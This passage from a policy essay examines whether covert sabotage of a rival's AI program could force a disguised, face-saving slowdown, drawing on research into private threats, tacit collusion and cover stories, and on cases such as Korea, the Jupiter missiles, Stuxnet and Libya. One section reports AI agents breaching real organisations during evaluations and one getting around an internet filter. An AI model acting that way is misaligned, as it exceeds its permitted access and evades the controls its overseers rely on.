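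Robert Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) offers an explanation. When governments negotiate over important security matters, a threat can damage relations well beyond the issue in dispute. A government that cares only moderately about the issue will not take that risk, so a threat, whether public or private, is evidence that the government making it cares more than that. Other scholars, including Anne Sartori, have argued that governments also want to keep a reputation for honesty, which they would lose by bluffing too often.

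Both restraints apply only if the target knows who made the threat. A government that threatens through its ambassador risks its trade talks and its reputation, but a saboteur who expects to stay anonymous risks them only if the target identifies him. Sabotage discourages bluffing in a different way, because somebody has to carry it out. Austin Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in *Covert Communication* (2017) that covert operations can send credible messages to a rival, partly because they use up resources and risk exposure and escalation. A government with little interest in the matter is unlikely to spend years getting into a data centre just to appear interested.

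### The Alaska boundary

Kurizaki illustrated his argument with the dispute over the border between Alaska and Canada. Milestone Documents' *Theodore Roosevelt*, a commentary on one of the president's letters, traces the dispute to the gold rush in Canada's Klondike in the late 1890s. Canada then claimed territory that it, Britain and the United States had considered American since the 1867 purchase of Alaska from Russia. According to the Theodore Roosevelt Center, winning the dispute would have given Canada the port of Skagway and the shore approaches to three mountain passes.

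Britain still conducted Canada's foreign relations, and in 1903 it agreed with the United States to put the Alaska boundary dispute to six jurists. Three were American, two were Canadian and one was Lord Alverstone, the Lord Chief Justice of England. That summer Roosevelt wrote to Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Supreme Court justice who was visiting England, and allowed him to show the letter privately to Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary. Roosevelt wrote that if the tribunal failed to agree, he would ask Congress for the authority to run the boundary where the Americans claimed it. In September he wrote to John Hay, his secretary of state, that he was willing to end the negotiations and seize the territory, which he thought would be unpleasant mostly for the British and Canadians. In October Alverstone sided with the Americans on the main points, and Canada lost most of what it had claimed.

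Everyone could see the concession, but London could attribute it to a judge's reading of an old treaty. Roosevelt wanted this, and told Holmes he hoped for a result that people in both countries could regard as the view of their own representatives. A coercer who wants the territory more than the credit has good reason to support the target's cover explanation.

The case is weaker evidence for the argument than it looks. All three governments had treated the land as American for thirty years, so Alverstone might have voted as he did without any threat. The tribunal also failed to convince the Canadians. Both Canadian members refused to sign the award, and many Canadians concluded that Britain had betrayed them to please Washington. The British government could bear this because the angriest people were not its own voters. A government that shrank its own AI program would not have that protection.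 Chamberlain also knew exactly who was threatening him, what the Americans wanted and when the tribunal would meet.

### Vows on both sides

Ahmer Tarar and Bahar Leventoğlu (2009), in *Public Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, gave another reason to negotiate in private. In their model, each side knows how much the other stands to lose from a war, so neither needs to prove its resolve. The leaders make public commitments anyway, because a leader whose voters will punish him for accepting less can hold out for more. If both do this, they can end up in a war that neither wanted.

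For example, suppose that two states are dividing something worth 100, and that a war would leave each with an expected 40. Any division that gives each side more than 40 is better for both than fighting. If one leader vows to accept no less than 55, and breaking the vow would cost him 20, he really would rather fight than take 50, since 50 less 20 is only 30. The other side does better to accept 45 than to fight, so the vow pays. If both leaders make the same vow, they need 110 between them and have only 100. They fight, and each ends up with 40 when he could have had 50. (These numbers are again invented.)

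An AI race could produce the same trap if one president vowed that no foreign power would ever slow his program and the other vowed never to let it reach a certain point. Both would do better to talk before making any public vows. Tarar and Leventoğlu use this to argue for secret negotiations, and the argument also applies to unacknowledged sabotage as long as both governments stay silent. But a leader who is alone in making a vow gets the larger share, so a target that intends to hold out may gain by publishing what it knows about the sabotage and promising never to submit. The coercer might therefore take silence as a sign that the target will give in, although the target may also keep quiet to repair its defences.

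### Evidence on private threats

Whether secrecy helps the coercer depends on how much credibility a threat loses when it is private. Makito Takei's *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, a 2023 preprint published in a journal the following year, reports the experiment closest to this question. It was a conjoint experiment with 1,203 American respondents, which randomly varied several features of a scenario to estimate the effect of each. Both public and private threats made respondents think a country more likely to stand firm, and public threats did so only slightly more. The effect of public threats depended on domestic conditions in the threatening country, which Takei interpreted as a sign of audience costs.

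If a hidden threat can be a third less believable than an open one and still work as well, a small loss of credibility does not undermine Kurizaki's argument. But the respondents were outside observers judging a country's resolve, not leaders deciding whether to yield, and the private threats they read about were still put into words.

Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, looked more closely at what a coercer gives up by staying private. They asked 1,404 Americans to imagine that a foreign country was considering a threat to remove an American military base by force, and then compared an empty threat with no threat, as Tomz had. Respondents expected the foreign leader's approval at home to be 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat. Before they learned the outcome, the threat also raised the share who expected an attack by 21.8 points if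 the country was a democracy and 23.7 points if it was a dictatorship. The differences between the two kinds of regime were not statistically significant.

People in a target state can therefore recognise that a foreign leader has made it harder for himself to back down, and they do not seem to think that only democratic leaders can do this. An American and a Chinese coercer would both lose some credibility by avoiding public threats. The loss may be smaller than the survey suggests. Takei and colleagues themselves mention historical evidence that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, paid little attention to American domestic politics during the Cuban missile crisis. And if, as Snyder and Borghard concluded, leaders seldom suffer for making empty threats, a coercer loses little credibility by keeping a threat secret.

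The best evidence from real leaders comes from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union tried to push the Western allies out of West Berlin. For *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018), Katagiri and Min collected more than 18,000 documents. State Department cables recorded what Soviet officials said in private, transcripts of broadcasts and press releases recorded what they said in public, and White House papers showed how American leaders interpreted Soviet behavior. Katagiri and Min coded a sample of passages by hand, then used it to train a statistical model to identify which of the remaining passages expressed a Soviet willingness to use force or an American perception of it. They also counted 91 hostile acts in newspaper reports, most of them the detention or halting of military convoys. They then compared the private statements, public statements, American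 perceptions and hostile acts week by week.

Hostile acts had the largest effect on the White House. When Katagiri and Min counted only statements by senior Soviet officials, one more hostile act in a week eventually raised the number of worried White House documents by about 12 to 15 per cent of the weekly average. One more private threat raised it by 5 to 8 per cent, and one more public threat by 2 to 3 per cent, an estimate they could not distinguish from zero. They attribute the difference between private and public threats to the volume of public statements. Soviet spokesmen made so many, aimed at several audiences at once, that American officials could neither keep up with them nor tell which ones were meant for Washington. Private statements were fewer and more consistent.

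This ranking reverses the usual theory, in which public words are the most credible and private words the least. It fits an AI dispute quite well, since American and Chinese officials speak about AI constantly and to many audiences, and one more warning in a speech might pass unnoticed. But Katagiri and Min assume that if Soviet threats and American worries rose together, the threats helped to cause the worries. They also measured what the White House believed, not whether it gave way, and the Western allies stayed in Berlin. The most important limitation is that Khrushchev had already stated his demand publicly in November 1958, when he gave the allies six months to withdraw, so a Soviet diplomat who made a private threat about Berlin did not have to explain what he wanted.

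### When the only message is a broken machine

Sabotage differs from the threats in these models and studies because the harm comes first. In Kurizaki's game, the receiver can concede before it suffers anything. The leaders of a sabotaged program have already lost a training run or a cooling system, and no concession will bring it back. They have a reason to yield only if they expect further harm. An attack can make further harm seem more likely, because it shows that the coercer had the means and the will. But if engineers find and repair the flaw that let the attacker in, the leaders may decide that the coercer has used its best weapon and could not repeat the attack. A second failure by a different route would probably worry them more than a larger first one.

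The leaders may also have to guess what the attacker wants. If they concede too little, the attacks continue and they have gained nothing. They might also concede more than they needed to, which would benefit the attacker, but that risk makes yielding less attractive to them at all.

They may even take the damage for an accident and simply order repairs. This doubt compounds their doubt about what the attacker wants. For the hidden threat that needs $P$ above 0.4, suppose that a saboteur would strike again with a probability of 0.7 unless the target met its demand. If the leaders are 80 per cent sure that the damage was sabotage and, if it was, 80 per cent sure what would satisfy the attacker, complying reduces the expected chance of further harm by $0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.8$, or about 0.45, so they yield. If they are only 75 per cent sure of each, the figure is about 0.39 and they refuse,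 even though they are fairly confident on both points.

Even an unmistakable action can confuse the people it is aimed at. Katagiri and Min describe the night of 24 October 1973, when President Nixon's administration put American forces on high alert worldwide to show resolve to the Soviet Union during the Yom Kippur War. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had no intention of fighting and could not see what had provoked the alert. Many of his colleagues concluded that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal, while others underestimated how serious the alert was. They say it took private communication to resolve the standoff. The leaders of a sabotaged AI program might know even less than the Soviet leaders, who at least knew who had raised the alert and when.

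The Berlin findings support following sabotage with a private explanation, since actions made the strongest impression and private words were more precise than public ones. The damage would show that the threat was serious. In the message, the sender would identify itself, limit the demand and promise to stop the attacks. This is the most favourable case for face-saving compliance, because the leaders would know who was coercing them and what was demanded, while the public would not.

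In a summary of the Berlin research, Min warns that talks that begin at the top are less likely to stay private and more likely to turn into public posturing. That favours using intelligence officers or junior diplomats, rather than presidents, to deliver a secret threat. Kennedy and Khrushchev did exchange private letters about Berlin in 1961, though, and Kennedy insisted that neither side even hint at them in public. The target may also wonder whether a junior messenger speaks for his government. And whoever delivers the threat admits the sabotage to at least one foreign official, who can repeat it.

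## Whether a voluntary or technical explanation would be believed

A cover explanation works only if both governments keep quiet about the sabotage and onlookers don't work it out. Governments have often kept quiet about far bigger things than a ruined training run. Fooling onlookers is harder, because they can infer much from when a slowdown happens and who wanted it.

### Enemies who keep each other's secrets

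*Secret Wars* (Carson 2018) examines foreign powers that secretly took part in other countries' wars. Rival great powers almost always found out, but they often kept the discovery from the public. Carson argues that they did so because both sides wanted to keep the war small. If the public learned that a rival's soldiers were fighting, hawks would demand retaliation, and a leader who preferred restraint might have to give in. Staying silent also showed the rival that the leader wanted to limit the war. Carson's earlier article, *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), calls this "tacit collusion", in which each government stays quiet out of self-interest, without any agreement between them.

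The air war over Korea is one of his clearest cases. On 1 November 1950, Soviet jet pilots attacked American aircraft near the Yalu River, on the border between North Korea and China. Stalin had sent them reluctantly because he did not want a war with the United States, but China had no air force to protect the bridges its troops were about to cross. In an interview with American RadioWorks, *Avoiding World War III*, the historian Kathryn Weathersby said that the planes had Chinese markings, and that the pilots wore Chinese uniforms and had orders to speak Korean over the radio. They also had to avoid territory that United Nations forces held, so that nobody could capture a pilot who was shot down.

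The Americans soon heard Russian on the radio, and they knew that China had no trained fighter pilots. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) reports that US intelligence agencies concluded that a "de facto air war" was under way with the Soviet Union and that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved. In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020), reviewer John Schuessler puts the number of Soviet personnel over the whole war at 40,000 to 70,000.

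President Truman's administration did not tell the American public that Soviet pilots were fighting in Korea. Paul Nitze, who ran policy planning at the State Department, said that if it had disclosed the facts "the American public would demand retaliation", and the administration did not want war with the Soviets. Korean War Educator, a website on the history of the war, quotes him and adds that an American reporter confirmed the Russians' presence in 1951 and a general admitted it, but both governments went on denying it. The Soviet government told its public only that the dead pilots had been on a "special mission".

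A secret can leak and still be useful. Winter-Levy stresses the difference between knowledge and acknowledgement. Some Americans knew about the Soviet pilots, but as long as neither government admitted it, Truman did not have to respond. By the same reasoning, a cover explanation for an AI slowdown might work without convincing everyone, as long as no official statement forces the target's leaders to answer a charge of surrender. *Covert Action Reconsidered*, a review in the CIA's journal, describes the benefit of collusion as "bargaining space", which a leader loses once hawks at home are roused.

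In one survey, American respondents read a fictional report in which ships sank two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and observers said the ships looked Iranian. Support for escalation was nearly 14 points lower on a 100-point scale when Iran denied the attack than when it claimed responsibility, partly because respondents were less sure who had done it. In another version, satellite images, sailors' testimony and foreign intelligence all pointed to Iran. The denial's effect was less than a quarter as large in that version and was no longer statistically significant at the usual level. These respondents were judging an attacker's denial, not a target's excuse, but the result suggests that a weak story is more likely to be believed when people only suspect the truth than when they have strong evidence of it.

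### How far Korea resembles an AI race

Truman hid an attack rather than a concession. He did it to avoid having to retaliate, and both sides went on fighting. Carson's cases show that governments will help each other conceal a provocation. The face-saving argument holds only if they will also conceal that the provocation worked.

Carson said in an interview with E-International Relations, *Austin Carson* (2019), that his theory covers sustained covert campaigns in limited wars that could grow into larger ones, and that secrecy in peacetime covert action often has other motives. It therefore does not cover sabotage of a data centre in peacetime. Schuessler thinks great powers fought these limited wars in secret because they could tolerate losing them, and he would not expect the same restraint in a war over Taiwan. A government that believes AI will decide the balance of power may be equally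 unwilling to endure sabotage in silence.

Jessica Weeks, another of the reviewers, points out that silence is politically risky too. A democratic leader who conceals his response to a foreign threat can seem to be doing nothing, and if the truth leaks, voters may feel that he has evaded the usual checks on his power. Carson accepts that covert action can look like inaction, but suggests that a president can reassure hawkish legislators by briefing their committee behind closed doors. Such a briefing would backfire on a president who had yielded to sabotage, because hawks who learned of the sabotage would also learn why the program was shrinking.

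Silence may also encourage more sabotage. Carson warns that a government is more likely to intervene when it expects its rivals to keep its secrets, because intervening is then less risky. The same would apply to a saboteur whose victims always blamed their own software.

### What an audience can work out without proof

Circumstantial evidence can remain even if everyone involved stays silent. In *Cover Stories*, Joseph and Malis (2026) formally model how audiences interpret it. In the model, a leader wants some outcome, such as the fall of a foreign government, and can act publicly, covertly, both or not at all. Some leaders have scruples that rule out covert action, but the audience cannot tell whether its leader is one of them. It sees any public action, whether the outcome came about, and whether direct evidence of covert action surfaced. It then punishes the leader if it thinks she is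 more likely than not to be unscrupulous.

The leader's difficulty is what Joseph and Malis call "unexplained success", in which she gets what she wanted without visibly doing anything to cause it. The audience has to decide whether she was lucky or acted in secret. Its answer depends on transparency, the chance that a covert action would become known.

An example with invented numbers shows why. In a group of 1,000 leaders, 600 are scrupulous and do nothing, and 120 of them get the outcome by luck. Of the 400 unscrupulous leaders, 200 also do nothing, and 40 of those are lucky. The other 200 act covertly, and 140 succeed. If half of all covert actions come to light, 70 of these successes stay hidden. The audience then sees 230 unexplained successes, and because 120 of them (52 per cent) belong to scrupulous leaders, it gives the leader the benefit of the doubt. If only one covert action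 in ten comes to light, 126 covert successes stay hidden, the scrupulous share falls to 42 per cent, and the audience punishes a leader against whom it has no proof.

A leader in a secretive system therefore needs something to explain her success. In the model, she creates a cover story by taking a public action that she privately expects to achieve little, so that she can credit it with the result. The cover story works only if the audience is unsure whether the action was effective, and it is worthwhile only if the action places a fairly small burden on her. Its drawback is that the action makes the audience more suspicious until the outcome arrives.

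Their main case is Guatemala in 1954, where the CIA trained and armed rebels to overthrow President Jacobo Arbenz. Frank Wisner, a senior CIA official, warned colleagues that "a strong circumstantial case could be as effective as actual evidentiary material". While the rebels prepared, President Eisenhower denounced a shipment of Czechoslovak arms to Arbenz and ordered a naval blockade, and his diplomats attacked Guatemala at the Organization of American States. After Arbenz fell, American officials pointed to these open measures. A historian who investigated in 1956 concluded that international bodies had helped bring Arbenz down by failing to act, and that evidence tying American officials to the plot was difficult to find.

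Officials thought some of the public measures would do little good or even strengthen Arbenz, which Joseph and Malis take as evidence against the obvious alternative explanation, that Eisenhower simply tried everything at once. They concede that few documents from before a coup will spell out the excuse planned for afterwards, so their case rests partly on inference. Some observers doubted the story and suspected the United States soon afterwards, but not strongly enough to do the damage that officials had feared.

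### From the saboteur's story to the target's

Joseph and Malis model a leader who hides how she got what she wanted, whereas a target that scales back its AI program hides why it gave up something it wanted. Applying their reasoning to the target therefore extends the model in a way they have not proposed or tested.

Their reasoning fits the coercer more directly. If a rival's largest project stops for no visible reason, the coercer has an unexplained success. It could open public talks on AI safety beforehand and credit them when the rival slows down. That would help both governments, since the target could say the talks had persuaded it.

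For the target, the equivalent problem is an unexplained retreat. A president who has promised to win the AI race and then cancels its largest training run without giving a reason invites reporters to look for one. By extension, a good cover explanation should be something that could really have caused the slowdown and that outsiders cannot easily check. The president should also raise it early, since complaints about unreliable chips are more believable if they began months before the cancellation than if they began that day. But unlike the leader in the model, who chooses when to act, the target may have no time to do this, because the saboteur chooses when the machines fail.

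In a country with a free press and engineers who talk freely, a secret is more likely to leak, so if nothing leaks, the public has better grounds for believing the official explanation. In a closed country, the absence of leaks proves little, so people may challenge an official explanation less but also trust it less.

### How common innocent slowdowns are

Onlookers who hear a government blame a technical fault should ask how often governments do so without being coerced. Suppose that rivals coerced 10 out of 100 slowdowns in AI programs. All 10 coerced governments blamed a fault, and so did 30 of the 90 that slowed down for their own reasons. Of the 40 slowdowns blamed on a fault, 10 were coerced, so the chance that any one of them was coerced is 25 per cent.

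Now suppose that innocent slowdowns are rare. Rivals again coerced 10 governments, all of which blamed a fault, but only 15 others slowed down, and 5 of those blamed a fault. The chance that a government blaming a fault was coerced is now 10 in 15, or 67 per cent. The coerced governments give the same excuse and are just as careful, but fewer innocent governments give that excuse too.

In the earlier example, leaders could avoid covert damage of 6 by giving up something worth 4 and risking a capitulation cost of 5. They yielded only if the chance of being found out was below 40 per cent. If they expect to lose face in proportion to the audience's suspicion, they yield when it is 25 per cent and refuse when it is 67 per cent. The audience in Joseph and Malis's model would instead impose no penalty at 25 per cent and the full penalty at 67 per cent.

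The choice of excuse also matters. In both examples, coerced governments were three times as likely as the others to blame a fault, so giving that excuse made them more suspect. They would attract less suspicion by giving the reason honest governments give most often. If the other 60 innocent slowdowns in the first example were for safety, and all 10 coerced governments had also cited safety, the chance that a government citing safety had been coerced would have been 10 in 70, or about 14 per cent.

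Onlookers also judge an explanation by its timing. Suppose a rival issued a warning shortly before 8 of 10 coerced slowdowns, but before only 3 of 30 innocent ones blamed on faults. When a reported fault follows a warning, the chance of coercion is then 8 in 11, or 73 per cent, even though innocent faults are common overall. A coercer that wants its target to be able to yield quietly should therefore avoid public threats just before it strikes.

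### The pauses of 2026

Innocent pauses became much more common in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reported in August, in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face", that OpenAI had paused part of its latest models' reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks. OpenAI said in September, in "Path to Astra", that it had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

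Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In a 31 August post, "Improving our alignment and security efforts", it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, covering training, evaluation and other work in which its most capable models use tools. It gave no restart date, saying it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. News agencies differed about the cause. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that had got around an internet filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

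Nothing suggests that a foreign government coerced either company. But a government that wanted to disguise a forced slowdown can now cite several recent examples. The conflicting reports about OpenAI also show that even an innocent pause can leave outsiders unsure of the exact reason.

The protection is limited because onlookers will compare a slowdown with similar ones. The earlier slowdowns were company decisions, and the completed pauses lasted weeks. They would make a similar pause at one laboratory look ordinary, but would lend much less credibility to an eighteen-month halt ordered by a president. Innocent pauses can also lead onlookers to expect more evidence. OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, published reports on the Hugging Face attack. A government that announced a safety pause and published nothing about what had gone wrong might now seem to be hiding something.

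### Syria and Iran

Two governments whose nuclear programs were attacked covertly or without acknowledgment show how targets explain themselves, though neither is a clear example of compliance.

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria that American officials later identified as a nuclear reactor. Syria's state news agency said that air defences had confronted Israeli planes, which had dropped munitions without causing damage. President Bashar al-Assad then told the BBC that Israel had hit an unused military building. Israel officially said nothing, and David Makovsky reported in "The Silent Strike", a 2012 *New Yorker* article, that its leaders hoped this silence would let Assad avoid retaliating. Assad did not retaliate, and Syria cleared the site.

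The bombs had already destroyed the reactor, so Assad had no program left to give up there. He could only decide whether to retaliate and whether to try again. He also had a reason to lie besides saving face, because admitting to a secret reactor would have meant admitting that Syria had broken its obligations to nuclear inspectors. The case still shows that an attacker and its victim can both keep quiet through the first weeks, when pressure to retaliate is likely to be greatest. The United States published its evidence in April 2008, more than seven months after the strike, and Syria kept denying that the reactor had existed.

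Iran's response to Stuxnet was more open. A security firm in Belarus identified the worm in June 2010. In September, Iranian officials said it had infected the personal computers of staff at the Bushehr nuclear power plant but had not damaged the main systems. In November, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that enemies had used software to cause problems for a "limited number" of centrifuges, and said Iranian experts had dealt with it.

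Iran thus admitted the sabotage but minimised the damage. This is nearly the opposite of a cover explanation, which a yielding government would use to hide the enemy's part in its decision. Iran was not yielding, so it could name an enemy and claim to have defeated it.

People who had taken part in the operation told David Sanger, for his June 2012 account in the *New York Times*, that they had wanted the Iranians to blame their own mistakes. Deception of that kind protects the secret, but leaders who believe the damage was accidental have no reason to yield.

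### Letting a third party take the blame

A leader can sometimes avoid needing to be believed by letting someone else recommend the concession. Todd Allee and Paul Huth (2006) argued in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement* that leaders in territorial disputes turn to international courts and arbitrators when a negotiated concession would do them serious political damage at home, because a legal ruling gives them cover. Kyle Beardsley and Nigel Lo (2014), in *Third-Party Conflict Management and the Willingness to Make Concessions*, considered how outside involvement, by mediators as well as courts, can help leaders make concessions they would find hard to make alone.

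This agrees with the Chinese survey in which United Nations mediation made a retreat more acceptable, and with Roosevelt's use of a tribunal over Alaska. The public only has to accept that a respectable body recommended the change, rather than believe in a fault that never happened.

No court has authority over the size of a training run, but an international panel of scientists could recommend a limit, and a government under covert pressure could announce that it was following the advice. The panel would need a reason to examine the issue and enough independence to be believed. It might also recommend a looser limit than the coercer wanted. The evidence from courts may overstate how well this method works, since governments that agree to arbitration are often already prepared to lose.

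### Who could spoil the story

Insiders can expose any cover explanation. Joseph and Malis describe how Australia's intelligence service bugged the offices of East Timor's negotiators during talks over oil and gas. Australia attributed the favourable treaty it won in 2006 to hard bargaining and expensive lawyers, and East Timor accepted this. The story collapsed when a whistleblower came forward after learning that a former foreign minister had taken a position with the oil company that profited most. A sabotaged AI laboratory would have many potential whistleblowers, including engineers who resented being blamed for a fault they had not caused.

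Outsiders have also become better at uncovering secrets. Winter-Levy lists commercial satellite images, smartphones, social media and private investigators such as Bellingcat, the group that apparently unmasked the Russian agents sent to poison Sergei Skripal in Britain. Such investigators could not easily see inside a corrupted training run, but they might notice that the official explanation did not match the repairs, or that the same fault had appeared at several sites.

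The coercer also knows the truth and may want credit for it. Carson gives two reasons for it to stay silent. Publicity would invite pressure from its own hawks, and it would show the target that the coercer cared little about limiting the conflict. Both reasons weaken once the dispute is over. The Korean armistice came in July 1953, and that September the commander of the American Fifth Air Force said publicly that whole formations of Russian-flown jets had fought in the war, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, *SOVIET PILOTS IN KOREA*. Even so, the Air Force's official history, published thirty years after the armistice, still suggested that the pilots were Chinese, according to the Washington Times (2003).

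The target's leaders should therefore expect the coercer to keep the secret only while silence is useful to it, and that may end while they are still in politics. A president near the end of his last term has less to fear from disclosure than a party leader who hopes to rule for another decade. John Kennedy's secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey stayed hidden long enough to protect him, but his brother Robert still worried that a letter about it might one day ruin his own career.

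A declared doctrine such as MAIM, which calls for common knowledge, makes every slowdown more suspect. Suppose it leads people to believe that rivals cause 40 in every 100 slowdowns, instead of 10. If all 40 coerced governments blame a fault, and so do a third of the other 60, then 40 of the 60 governments reporting a fault were coerced. That is 67 per cent, the same as when innocent reports of a fault were rare, although they are now common.

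The suspicion would also hurt governments that nobody has coerced. If every pause looks like giving in to coercion, a president with a real safety problem has a reason not to pause. Each leader who decides against pausing makes uncoerced pauses rarer, so the next one looks more suspicious.

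## Five concessions whose cause or existence was hidden

In 1963 the United States withdrew nuclear missiles from Turkey and concealed the reason. Libya gave up its unconventional weapons in 2003 and insisted that nobody had forced it to. Taiwan, Iraq and Iran each stopped work or destroyed weapons that they had not admitted to. None of the five governments was reacting mainly to sabotage, so the cases can't show whether sabotage would have made them yield. The cases are better evidence on the fifth premise, because historians can follow what happened to each concession after a government disguised it.

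### The Jupiter missiles

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey in exchange for the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba. President Kennedy's formal reply promised not to invade Cuba but did not mention Turkey. That evening he sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would also remove the Jupiters. Dobrynin reported in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962) that Robert Kennedy had asked for four or five months to withdraw them and had said that the president could say nothing in public about Turkey, because announcing the withdrawal would tear NATO apart. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified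 documents, the president also wanted to avoid appearing to concede to blackmail.

Only nine American officials, not including the vice-president, knew about the assurance, according to Burr and Nuti in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. One of the nine, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, later wrote that any Soviet reference to the assurance would make it "null and void". The Soviet government therefore had a strong reason not to claim credit for the missiles' removal, at least until the last one was taken down.

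When Khrushchev tried to put the understanding in a letter, Robert Kennedy gave the letter back. *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (Dobrynin, 1962) reports that Kennedy said he could offer only his word as a guarantee, and pointed out that his brother had kept an earlier oral promise to withdraw some American soldiers from Thailand. Three days earlier, Robert Kennedy had asked for international control over the missile sites in Cuba. The Soviet leaders therefore accepted much weaker assurances than they were asked to give, though the Jupiters stood in the open at fixed sites, so their removal would be hard to fake.

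American officials used modernization as the cover explanation, telling their allies that Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean would replace an obsolete and vulnerable missile. They avoided the word "withdrawal" in favor of "replace". They also removed the Jupiters from Italy, partly because removing only the Turkish ones would have been more conspicuous, and offered Italy newer short-range missiles as part of the same package. When the State Department called its ambassadors in Rome and Ankara home for consultations, it staggered their trips so that nobody would wonder why both had left at once. According to the National Security Archive (2023), embassies were to give photographers no help at the missile bases, but the department advised against stopping anyone from photographing the trucks outside, because too much secrecy would create a mystery.

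Many people suspected a trade anyway. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor with no official post, visited Rome in January 1963 and found that "almost everyone" he spoke to suspected a bargain with Moscow. Some of them pointed to the 1 April deadline. A State Department official had wanted to keep dates out of the talks to avoid raising this suspicion. The Italian prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, asked Kennedy and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, whether there had been a trade, and both denied it. McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk also denied it to Congress, though Burr and Nuti report that Senator John Stennis remained convinced there had been one. As with the Soviet pilots in Korea, the suspicion did Kennedy little harm while nobody in authority confirmed it.

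McNamara told the president on 25 April, in *Note from Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* (1963), that the last Jupiter in Turkey had come down the day before, almost six months after the promise. The Air Force planned to make the missiles "unidentifiable" by separating the engines, taking apart the other systems, and sending the warheads and guidance equipment back to the United States. Washington would have needed new missiles and Turkey's consent to host them in order to reverse the concession.

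The United States also had little wish to reverse the removal of the Jupiters from Turkey. The submarines were harder to destroy, and military planners expected the American force of strategic ballistic missiles to grow from 350 to about 800. In the earlier notation, $V$ was small and $K$ was large, the case in which concealment should help most. Bundy called the explanation he and his colleagues gave incomplete but plausible and accurate, since the crisis had convinced Kennedy that he did not want the Jupiters there.

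The concealment caused problems for others. Turkish generals, who did not know why the missiles were leaving, feared that the United States was abandoning them. Washington had planned to cut Turkey's military aid to $120 million, but to keep the generals from stalling, the State Department let its negotiator discuss equipment worth up to $150 million. The secrecy hurt Khrushchev more, because the public saw his retreat from Cuba but not Kennedy's from Turkey. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, Cuba was one of their complaints.

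In 1970 the former Turkish prime minister İsmet İnönü told his parliament that the Americans had made a deal. Ten years later the historian Barton Bernstein used declassified papers in *Cuban Missile Crisis* to establish that Kennedy had privately made a "hedged promise" to withdraw the Jupiter missiles. In 1989 Kennedy's former speechwriter Theodore Sorensen admitted that he had cut an explicit reference to the deal from Robert Kennedy's memoir. By then both Kennedys had been dead for more than twenty years, and nobody proposed returning the missiles to Turkey.

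### Libya's "own free will"

Libya was under much more visible pressure. The United States had embargoed trade with it since 1986, and the United Nations imposed sanctions in 1992 over the bombing of two airliners. Hart and Kile recount in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles* that the head of Libyan intelligence approached the British secret service in March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. Secret talks with Britain and the United States followed. In October a coalition of governments intercepted a German-owned freighter carrying centrifuge parts to Tripoli. This seizure was the closest any of the five cases came to covert disruption of a program, and the public learned of it only after Libya had yielded.

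On 19 December 2003, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. Its statement, reproduced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, said that Libya had made the decision "with its own free will". The Arms Control Association noted that this did not end speculation about Libya's motive.

Britain and the United States, Libya's two negotiating partners, treated the claim differently. The Washington Times (2003) quoted Prime Minister Tony Blair as saying that countries could abandon such programs "voluntarily and peacefully". According to PBS (2003), President George W. Bush said that the war in Iraq had sent a clear message to countries like Libya. In an account from a collection of documents by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, Bush insisted that the time had come to announce the news. In March 2004 the US government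 went further and showed the press crates of Libyan equipment that looked captured. An official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, said the Libyans were unhappy because the display hurt them at home and in the Arab world.

By then Libya could reverse little of what it had conceded. Between January and March 2004 it had shipped its centrifuges, sensitive nuclear materials and the weapon designs it had bought to the United States. Russia removed 13 kilograms of fuel assemblies containing highly enriched uranium. A coercer that wants to boast has good reason to wait until the concession is irreversible, so a target that understands this has an incentive to concede slowly.

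Libya's innocent explanation may have been partly true. Hart and Kile report that Libya had signalled interest in better relations throughout the 1990s, and its prime minister said the weapons were consuming scarce resources for little military or political gain. The nuclear program was also weak. Libya had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges, but its scientists completed only the smallest of their three test cascades, which had nine machines. Like Kennedy, Muammar Gaddafi was giving up something of doubtful value.

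Libya invited inspectors in but hid some of its chemical weapons from them for seven years, and these came to light only after rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011. *Libya Submits Initial Chemical Weapons Declaration* (2004), from the OPCW, the organisation that polices the chemical weapons ban, described Libya's declaration as complete. The declaration listed about 23 tonnes of mustard gas and no filled munitions. By February 2011 Libya had destroyed roughly 55 per cent of the declared bulk mustard, according to NTI's *Libya Chemical Overview*. Horner's *OPCW Prepares for More Libya Inspections* (2011) reported that the new authorities had disclosed two further sites. OPCW inspectors then confirmed that the old government had withheld chemical weapons, most of them artillery shells (OPCW, 2012).

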